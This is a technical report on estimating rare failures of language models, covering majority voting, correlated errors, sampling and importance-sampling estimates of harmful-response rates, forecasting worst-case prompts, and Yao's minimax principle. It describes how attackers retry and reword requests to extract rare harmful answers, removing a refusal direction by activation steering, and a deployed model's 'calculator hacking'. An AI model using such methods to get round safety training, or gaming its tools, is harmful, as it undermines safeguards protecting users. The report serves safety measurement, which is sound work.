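Taking the majority of 64 answers raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the individual questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Accuracy fell on most questions because the models' most common answer to them was wrong. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, voting lowers that to nearly zero, whereas if it's right 60% of the time, voting raises that to nearly 100%. The average still rose slightly because the gains, though on fewer questions, were larger than the losses.

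By a standard formula, N votes whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ carry as much information as N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent votes. In the coin-flip model ρ is 0, so every vote counts in full, and in the blind-spot model ρ is 1, so any number of votes is worth one. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts at a competition problem with a ρ of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent attempts. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many votes there are. Bahuguna's ratios of 25.5 and 17.1 are values of the denominator in this formula, so Qwen's 64 votes were worth about 2.5 independent votes and Llama's about 3.7.

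These are small models from 2024. Larger ones are right more often, but they also repeat their errors. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 members of a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from three OpenAI models of the GPT-4.1 family. In 77% of the trials on GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 samples, and 48% of those highly consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was consistently wrong for everyone who asked, although they had all written their own prompts. In a smaller check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was highly consistent on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong.

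Some of this consistency has little to do with the science in the questions. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the majority accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50% to 29%, so the model had partly been choosing answers by their position in the list. Ding also suspects that the official key is wrong on a few questions, which would mean that a model that consistently answered them correctly was marked wrong.

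Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. On average over five benchmarks, the share of problems that the models got right in fewer than half of the samples fell from 36.9% without reasoning to 13.6% with it. But two wrong answers to the same problem became more likely to match, which makes them harder to outvote. The chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons, and for the larger model on 500 mathematics problems it rose from 30% to 49%. On those problems, taking eight samples instead of one recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy, both for models that reason and for models that don't.

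Rewording the question doesn't reliably help either. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested models from two leading families on variants of the same financial questions. Of the models' wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and 77.7% of these were identical in every variant.

### Asking different models

Sampling a model again only redraws its tokens. Asking a separately trained model also changes the training randomness and the developer's choices of data and design. In Chang and colleagues' small models, changing the training randomness moved some of the weak spots. If most errors came from these sources, a vote among different models would remove them.

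Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different architectures.

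So the models that a developer would most like to combine are also the most likely to make errors on the same inputs. A common use of voting is to have several models judge which of two responses is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time. The majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right only 93.3% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the judges averaged 71% accuracy individually, and their majority vote was 68% accurate.

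Hossain and colleagues also tried adding weaker models, which made more errors, but errors much less correlated with those of the strong models. A panel of six strong and five weak models carried as much information as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six strong ones alone. The larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, still below the 93.3% of the three best judges.

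*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when several models were wrong they usually picked the same wrong option, so the right answer could be outvoted.

A method that picks one of several models' answers, as every kind of vote does, can't have accuracy higher than 1 minus the share of questions that all the models get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this share for 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and mistakes in the answer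 key could account for some of it. Chen's estimate from the correlations between pairs of models was only about 2%, so the pairwise data understated how often the whole group fails. Combining models is more useful if the system may decline to answer when they disagree, but the system then answers fewer questions.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has also worked very well. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi with a language model. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or just over a million. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, gets roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so without voting it would make about a thousand mistakes.

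The researchers split the task into single moves and called the model separately for each one. Every prompt contained the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k), where k is the required lead. With p = 99.9% and k = 3, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million steps succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The actual run finished without a mistake.

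The formula assumes that p is above one half on every step, and Meyerson and colleagues checked something close to this before starting. They ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. A blind-spot model with the same accuracy would have failed on the same ten or so steps in both runs. For this task, GPT-4.1 mini was therefore close to the coin-flip model. This is probably largely because every step applies the same explicit rules to a slightly different position. No step is much harder than the others, and the model never has to find the strategy itself.

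The errors were not perfectly independent, however. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. This happened less often when the system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which the researchers took as signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

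The same voting rule fails on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of pieces on a line have to swap places. According to *LEAD* (2026), some steps are much harder than the rest, and on these the model keeps choosing the same wrong move, so more votes don't help. A user can repeat the 10,000-step check to find out in advance whether voting will work on a task, but only if they know the right answers and the test questions resemble later ones, which may not hold if an attacker chooses the later questions.

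### Retrying until something fails

Voting requires most of the runs to be right, but someone who wants a failure needs only one run to go wrong. If a prompt fails with probability p each time, at least one of k tries fails with probability 1 − (1−p)^k. This formula gives the 63% chance for a thousand attempts at 0.1% each. For p = 1/10,000, the chance is again 63% after 10,000 tries, and it is 95% after 30,000.

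An attacker who needs only one wrong answer can therefore succeed even when a majority vote over the same answers would be right. If someone asks the coin-flip model one question 25 times, at least one answer is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%, but a majority vote over those 25 answers is almost never wrong. If the developer takes the vote first and shows only the majority answer, an attacker would need about 4.3 million attempts for a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer. Each attempt would require 25 runs of the model.

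Repeating the same prompt achieves nothing against the blind-spot model, so the attacker changes the prompt. If one prompt in ten is bad, 22 prompts chosen at random include at least one bad one with probability 90%, and that prompt works every time, however many votes the developer takes. For prompts x₁ to x_k with different failure probabilities, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1−p(x₁))·…·(1−p(x_k)). An attacker who notices that some kinds of prompt come closer to working can try only those kinds from then on.

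Retrying also helps people with good intentions, as long as they can recognize success. If a model solves a mathematics problem once in a thousand attempts and a program can check each solution, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing a correct one. A vote over the same attempts would almost certainly return a wrong answer.

Failure probabilities this small are easy to miss in testing. If a prompt fails with probability p = 1/10,000 and a developer samples it a hundred times, the developer will see no failures 99% of the time.

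## Measuring the failure rate on one fixed prompt

The direct way to measure a prompt's failure probability p(x) is to send x to the model many times and divide the number of failures by the number of tries. Here x is the whole input, including any hidden instructions the developer puts before the user's words.

### How many samples it takes

If a system fails on the prompt with probability p, then n samples contain np failures on average, and the actual number typically differs from this by about √(np). The relative error of the estimated failure rate is therefore about 1/√(np). If p is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples contain one failure on average, and the estimate is typically off by about 100%. Reducing the error to 10% requires about 100 failures, or a million samples.

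A test without any failures doesn't show that p is zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1−p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n samples without a failure, p is at most 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 10,000 samples, the bound is 3 in 10,000. The 95% describes the test. If p were 3 in 10,000, about one test in twenty would still have no failures.

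This bound is weak if many people will send the prompt. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, another 10,000 tries would produce at least one failure 95% of the time. The bound also weakens when a developer tests many prompts, since some of them may show no failures by luck. To hold for all of 313 prompts with 95% confidence, it has to rise from 3 to about 8.7 in 10,000 (by the union bound). It would take about 10^39 samples without a failure to show that p is below 2^−128, so sampling alone can never establish the error rates that cryptographers ask for.

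### Ten thousand answers to the same request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, such as one asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The models' developers had trained them to refuse such requests, and none of the requests used a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Each model answered every request 10,000 times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Another model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

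| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding misses most of these failures because it usually produces the most likely kind of response, and refusals are by far the most likely. It also hides differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same score in the first column, but Llama failed on many more requests after 10,000 samples.

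The last column counts requests, so it doesn't show how often each one fails. A request with a p(x) of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, and one at 1 in 100,000 has a 10% chance. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore means, roughly, that three quarters of the requests have a p(x) of 1 in 10,000 or more.

This reading assumes that the judge is almost never wrong. If it mistook one safe response in 10,000 for a harmful one, a model that never gives a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. If the judge wrongly flagged safe responses at the same rate everywhere, the Olmo results would limit that rate to about 1 in 50,000, because a higher rate would have produced a flagged response on more than 17.9% of Olmo's requests. On that assumption, the judge's mistakes can explain at most about a quarter of Llama's 74%. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's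 style of refusal than on another's. A measured failure rate is roughly p plus the judge's rate of false alarms, so nobody can measure a p of one in a million with a judge that raises a false alarm once in 50,000 responses.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

*Importance sampling* needs fewer samples than plain sampling because it draws them from a different model that fails often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful response H to a prompt once in 10,000 tries and otherwise refuses, while a modified version gives H half the time. About 50 of 100 samples from the modified model will be H. The original model is 5,000 times less likely to produce H, so each H counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. That makes 0.01 failures in 100 samples, which is the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The count of 50 varies by about 5, so the estimate is accurate to about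 10%. Plain sampling would need a million samples for the same accuracy.

In general, let P(y) be the original model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and Q(y) the modified model's. With k responses y₁ to y_k from the modified model, the estimate is

p(x) ≈ (1/k) · the sum, over the harmful responses among them, of P(y_i)/Q(y_i).

The estimate is correct on average for any Q that gives some probability to every harmful response P can produce. The choice of Q determines how much the estimate varies between runs. The best Q would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as P does. Every ratio would then equal p(x), so a single sample would be enough, but nobody can build this Q without already knowing p(x).

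The researchers approximated it with *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusing, which they partly removed from the activations. Removing too much produces harmful text that the original model would hardly ever write, so the ratios vary enormously and the estimate is unreliable. To keep the two models close, they let the steered model write only the first part of a response before the original took over. After that, both models have the same token probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. The researchers could also mix the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at every token. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests and applied them to all the requests.

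With 1,000 samples per request, the importance sampling estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The researchers reported needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. That reduction is far smaller than the 10,000-fold one in the example with H, where the modified model was close to ideal. The researchers also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make things up, for instance when someone asks about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Again, importance sampling helped most where failures were rarest.

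The comparison doesn't establish agreement for the smallest estimates. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an estimate from 10,000 plain samples is off by about 100%. The comparison also left out every request on which plain sampling had found no failures, which was 82% of the requests for Olmo. For one request, the method's estimate of Phi-4's failure probability was 5 in a trillion, and checking this by plain sampling would take trillions of responses.

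Such estimates can be far too low if the modified model rarely gives a harmful response that the original gives more often. Suppose the model in the example has a second harmful response, J, which it gives once in 1,000 tries, but the modified model gives J only once in 100,000. The true failure rate is now 11 in 10,000. In 99% of runs of 1,000 samples from the modified model, J never appears and the estimate stays at about 1 in 10,000, which is 11 times too low. In the other 1% of runs, J counts as 100 failures and raises the estimate to about 10%. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every run gives a number that is much too low, and the samples contain no sign of the error. Mixing in the original model ensures that the modified model can produce every response the original can, but a particular response may still be very unlikely to appear in 1,000 samples. Importance sampling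 can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a prompt is dangerous than that it is safe.

The method also needs the probability of every token under both models, and steering requires the model's weights. A developer has these, but an outsider testing a commercial model usually doesn't.

### Editing one response at a time

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a method from physics that doesn't need the token probabilities. They studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, on a single prompt about a rhinoceros in a forest. Their rare event was hard-to-read text, as scored by a formula based on word and sentence length.

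The method starts with one response, cuts it off at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps either the old version or the new one, using a rule that favors text that is harder to read. After many rounds, the responses are much harder to read than the model's usual ones. The researchers repeated this with ten strengths of preference for difficult text and ten for easy text, then combined the results with ordinary samples and corrected for the preferences.

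The comparison used 4.2 million ordinary responses, and each method had the same budget of about 420 million tokens. The ordinary samples contained few or no responses at the extremes, while the editing method gave estimates for responses orders of magnitude rarer. Some of the hardest texts were a name followed by the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Nothing like this appears in the children's stories, but the model gives such repetition a high probability once it has begun.

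The estimates for the rarest texts are rough, and the researchers claim only the right order of magnitude. Some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the run length. Readability also suits the method unusually well, because every text has a readability score and the process can move towards difficult text in small steps. A judge that labels responses as harmful or safe labels nearly all of them safe, so its labels don't show the process which safe responses are closer to harmful. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded score that rises as a response gets closer to the failure. Somebody has to design that score, and it could miss kinds of failure its designer didn't think of.

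### Rewording the request

Even a perfect measurement of p(x) applies only to x, and small changes to the wording can matter more than thousands of repetitions. In the activation steering study, another model, Grok-3, wrote 25 rewordings of each request. It refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. The rewordings were not jailbreaks and mostly meant the same as the originals, but they often changed the estimated failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

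Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% when it was asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread". The same change raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimate from 0.02% to 45%. Someone who sends Phi-4 the original request 25 times has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, compared with at least 19% for someone who sends each of the 25 rewordings once.

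These are the worst of 25 rewordings, and the largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. The researchers therefore checked 100 of the requests by plain sampling, with 100 responses to each original and 100 to its worst rewording. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. The large shifts are therefore real. A typical rewording would have a smaller effect, but an attacker can pick the worst one.

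A low failure rate p(x) measured on one prompt doesn't carry over to a reworded prompt with the same meaning. The measurement is most useful when the developer controls the whole prompt, for example when a program sends the same instruction every night. Even then, the developer has to repeat the measurement after any change to the model.

### Predicting the worst of many prompts

If the prompts come from a known distribution, measurements on some of them can help predict the failure rates of others. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure rate p(x) is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if 1% of prompts fail more than 10% of the time, a batch of 100 prompts has a 63% chance of containing at least one such prompt.

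The same researchers tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings. They estimated F from a random 30% of the prompts, and the formula predicted the worst failure rates among the rest quite well. But rewordings of the same request ended up in both groups, so the test covered new wordings of familiar requests, not new topics. The method is also limited by the data. If no measured prompt has a p(x) above τ, the estimated F(τ) is 1, and the predicted chance of meeting such a prompt is zero, however many prompts arrive.

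Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for rare events such as record floods, offers a way to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to the failure probabilities of prompts and reports that among the worst prompts, −log p(x) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst 1% of prompts have a p(x) of at least 10^−8 and the worst 0.1% have one of at least 10^−4. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst 0.01% have a p(x) of at least 10^−2 and the worst 0.001% have one of at least 10^−1. From a test of 1,000 prompts, none of which fails in 1,000 tries, one would then predict that the worst of 100,000 prompts fails about one time in ten.

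The actual method makes the same calculation with a straight line. It transforms each probability to −log(−log p(x)), plots the ten highest values against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends a straight line through them. The theory explains why a line is plausible for many distributions, but it doesn't guarantee that the ten points are far enough into the tail.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values, had an average error of a factor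 of about 250. It also forecast too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method, and forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

In most of these experiments, p(x) was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so the same information in other words didn't count. The researchers could compute this probability in a single pass through the model, whereas measuring the chance of any harmful response takes many samples per prompt. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, although probabilities high enough to show up in a few hundred samples are also easier to forecast. The importance-sampling method could give better estimates of p(x) for such forecasts, at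 least for someone with access to the model's weights.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. The forecasts estimate the worst result of many random attempts, so they apply to someone who draws 90,000 prompts from the same generator, but not to someone who learns from each attempt.

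### Random prompts and deterministic answers

Some work on rare failures instead measures a distributional failure rate. If a model always picks the top-scoring token, each prompt either always fails or never does (apart from hardware noise), so the only randomness is in which prompt arrives.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case with transformers of one, two and four layers. They built prompts from random tokens, in one case weighted by how often each token occurs in Spanish text, and estimated the probability that the model's next token would be a particular unlikely one. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts, and they picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, with which plain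 sampling would usually find nothing. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, makes the general point that n random inputs give almost no information about behaviors much rarer than 1/n.

One approach was importance sampling over prompts, which searched for prompts that raise the target token's score and corrected for how unlikely they were in the original distribution. The other recorded the model's final internal activations on 65,536 random prompts and split each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It paired every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counted how many would produce the target token. This approach didn't search for bad prompts, which matters for arguments about certifying a model. Both approaches gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

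Parulekar and Liu's July 2026 re-evaluation, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, complicates this ranking. They point out that importance sampling often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and so returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle zeros, so they had adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The pairing method's two parts were uncorrelated but not independent, and it tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. They also propose a third estimation method, which had the least bias. Under a rule that treats both errors about equally, it beat the pairing method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. Under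 a rule that heavily penalizes underestimates, the pairing method could win because of its upward bias, so somebody checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it.

The third method is a form of *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one case in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, the probability of reaching the fourth level is 1 in 10,000. At each level, the program keeps the most severe cases and makes small random changes to them to produce a new set.

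*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to the prompts themselves, which requires only a model's responses. The rare events were responses of 20,000 tokens or more, which are expensive for the company that runs the model, and responses that repeat themselves endlessly. To make each prompt, a fixed procedure turned a random point in an abstract space into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. With the same surrogate for all ten open models, the estimated chance of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

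These percentages depend heavily on the surrogate. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the chance was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Both numbers are correct, because they are failure rates over different distributions of prompts. The researchers therefore recommend using the same surrogate to compare models, and they don't offer the results as estimates of what happens with real users.

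| Work | Prompt | Response | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Fixed | Random | Weights and token probabilities |
| Dorman and colleagues | Fixed | Random | Responses and a graded score |
| Jones and colleagues | Random | Random | Token probabilities, or many samples per prompt |
| Wu and Hilton | Random | Deterministic | Weights |
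| Eshra and colleagues | Random | Deterministic for the open models | Responses and a graded score |

For real users, the natural distribution is their past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the researchers run the same check on real traffic and compare the results.

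Across three releases of GPT-5-series models, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For prohibited content whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Tests on prompts chosen for being difficult predicted it correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a misbehavior that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and a real rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave, and fewer came from changes in what users asked. Because the same model graded the replies before and after release, the comparison can't reveal any misbehavior that this grader consistently misses.

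## Yao's minimax principle

Failure rates over a distribution of inputs, like the ones OpenAI predicts from past conversations, are much easier to measure than the failure rate on the worst input, so it would be useful to know when good results over distributions lead to good results on every input. In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed that the best randomized algorithm does exactly as well on its worst input as the best deterministic algorithm does on the hardest distribution of inputs.

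### The statement and its proof

Let there be a finite list of deterministic algorithms and a finite list of possible inputs, and let c(a, x) measure how badly algorithm a does on input x. This could be the running time, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the average of c is a failure rate. A randomized algorithm amounts to a random choice from the list of deterministic ones, because fixing the outcomes of all its coin flips makes it deterministic. In the table of inputs and coin outcomes from the start of this report, each column is a deterministic algorithm.

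Let R be a probability distribution over the algorithms and D a probability distribution over the inputs. Yao's principle is the equation

min over R of (max over x of the average of c(a, x), with a drawn from R) = max over D of (min over a of the average of c(a, x), with x drawn from D).

On the left, the designer first chooses a randomized algorithm, and an adversary then picks the worst input for it. On the right, the adversary first chooses a distribution over inputs, and the designer, who knows the distribution, picks the best deterministic algorithm for it.

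An averaging argument proves that the left side is at least as large as the right. For any R and D, let V be the average cost of running an algorithm drawn from R on an input drawn independently from D. R's average cost on its worst input is at least V, because a maximum is never below a weighted average. Similarly, at least one deterministic algorithm has an average cost of at most V over D. So the best deterministic algorithm for D has an average cost no greater than R's on its worst input.

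This half is enough to prove limits on randomized algorithms. For example, a program that sorts a million elements by comparing pairs has to tell apart all 1,000,000! possible orders, and each comparison has only two outcomes. Any deterministic program therefore needs at least log₂(1,000,000!) comparisons, or about 18.5 million, on average over randomly shuffled lists. So every randomized program has some list on which it needs at least that many on average over its own random choices. Quicksort with random pivots averages about 25 million on every list, and no program that compares pairs can cut that by much more than a quarter on all of them.

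The other half, that the two sides are equal, is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to games in which one player's loss is the other's gain and each has finitely many options. If both players may randomize, neither is worse off for announcing their best random strategy in advance.

### A game with two algorithms and two inputs

Suppose there are only two algorithms and two inputs, with these costs:

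| Algorithm | Cost on input 1 | Cost on input 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Either fixed algorithm costs 3 if the adversary knows which one it is. Flipping a fair coin between them costs 2 on average on each input, so the adversary's choice no longer matters. A biased coin would be worse, because the adversary would choose the input on which the more likely algorithm costs 3.

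If the adversary goes first and sends each input with probability 1/2, A and B both average 2, so the designer can't get below 2 even knowing the distribution. Both sides of Yao's equation are therefore 2. Without randomness, the result would be 3 if the designer went first and 1 if the adversary did.

The fair coin works only if the adversary can't see how it lands, because an adversary who could see it would make every run cost 3.

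### One distribution and every distribution

As the one-row table showed, an algorithm can do well on a single distribution and still always fail on some input. Good results on every distribution give a stronger guarantee, even if the algorithm differs from one distribution to the next. Suppose that for every distribution D, some program fails with probability at most ε when the input comes from D. Then, by Yao's principle, some mixture of these programs fails with probability at most ε on every input. In the diagonal table, for example, each of the 1,000 columns is a program that fails on only one input. Under any distribution, at least one input has a probability of 0.1% or less, so the program that fails only on that input fails with probability at most 0.1%. Picking a column at random for each run gives a failure rate of 0.1% on every input.

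*Boosting*, a standard method in machine learning, applies the same idea to a set of training examples. Suppose that for every possible weighting of the examples, a learner can find a simple rule that is wrong on at most a third of the weight. Then some mixture of these rules is wrong with probability at most 1/3 on each example. By the union bound that proves Adleman's theorem, 157 rules drawn from this mixture can be enough for a majority vote that is right on all of 10,000 examples. The requirement on the learner is much stricter than a good average score, because it must hold even for weightings that concentrate on the hardest examples. The result covers only the training examples, so the majority vote can still be wrong on new inputs.

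Yao's principle also doesn't provide the mixture. Finding it requires solving the game, and for most real systems the table of costs is far too large to write down.

### Does noise have power?

In 2008, two people who accepted all of this mathematics still disagreed about whether randomness helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, argued in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* that "noise hath no power" and that readers should look for a hidden assumption in a proof that a randomized algorithm does better.

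His example was an algorithm by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1. The algorithm predicts whatever the experts with the larger total weight predict, then halves the weight of each expert who was wrong. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, experts holding at least half of the total weight were wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes the total is at most n·(3/4)^M. An expert who has made m mistakes has a weight of (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total, so (1/2)^m ≤ n·(3/4)^M. Solving for M gives M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

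A randomized version picks each prediction with probability proportional to the total weight of the experts who favor it. Its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, where n is the number of experts and m is the number of mistakes the best expert makes. With 1,000 experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, this bound is about 152, compared with about 265 for the deterministic version.

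Yudkowsky explained the difference by what each proof assumes the environment knows. The deterministic bound holds even if the environment can predict the algorithm's every answer and arrange for slightly more than half of the weight to be wrong each time. The randomized bound is better, but it assumes that the same environment cannot see the coin flips, and it would no longer hold if the environment had a copy of the random string. He therefore predicted that on ordinary problems, where nobody is anticipating the algorithm's answers, the deterministic version would make fewer mistakes, provided that some experts are right more than half the time. He made an exception for real opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors and cryptography.

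Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in the discussion under *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He agreed that randomness never helps when the distribution of inputs is fixed, by the same averaging argument as in Yao's principle, but said that it provably can help on worst-case inputs. His first example compared a deterministic method that is always right with a random one that is almost always right, and a commenter objected that these solve different problems. Aaronson then gave an example in which neither method ever makes an error. A string of n bits contains exactly n/4 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and the algorithm must determine which half contains them. A deterministic algorithm may have to read n/4 + 1 bits, or 250,001 for a string of a million. An algorithm that reads random positions can stop at the first 1 it finds. Each read finds a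 1 with probability 1/4, so the algorithm needs about four reads on average for every string.

Yao's principle relies on the fact that when the input distribution is known, some deterministic algorithm does at least as well on average as any randomized one. Suppose all the ones in a string are at random positions within one half. A program that alternates between the two halves in a fixed order then needs only about four reads on average to find a one, like the randomized algorithm. But every fixed order has some strings on which it needs 250,001. The randomized algorithm averages about four reads on every string, over its own random choices, while a deterministic one does so only over a suitable distribution of strings.

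In the game with two inputs, someone who expects 70% of inputs to be input 1 should always run A, because its average cost is 1.6, compared with 2 for the coin. If the share turns out to be 30%, A's average cost is 2.4, while the coin's is still 2.

The remaining dispute was over how often anyone knows the distribution. *Can noise have power?* (2014) reprints the exchange. Yudkowsky held that once you know your distribution you should optimize for it, and that preparing for the worst case makes little sense if the environment isn't hostile. Aaronson answered that this "once" was "enormous", since programmers usually have only a vague idea of what typical inputs look like. He called theoretical computer science "mathematicized paranoia", but said that researchers assume a hostile environment because they don't know the distribution, not because they think the environment is out to get them.

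*The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay that sides with Aaronson, adds an engineering argument. A program can check on every run that its input has the required format, but it can't check from a single input that its inputs follow a required distribution. Any program that supplies those inputs then has to make assumptions about the distribution of its own inputs, and so on through the whole system.

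A comment under *Can noise have power?* gives a reason to expect bad inputs even without an opponent. The worst input for a short program has a short description, such as "a list that is already sorted" for quicksort with a fixed pivot. If simple inputs are more common than complicated ones, as they often are in practice, the worst case will come up fairly often.

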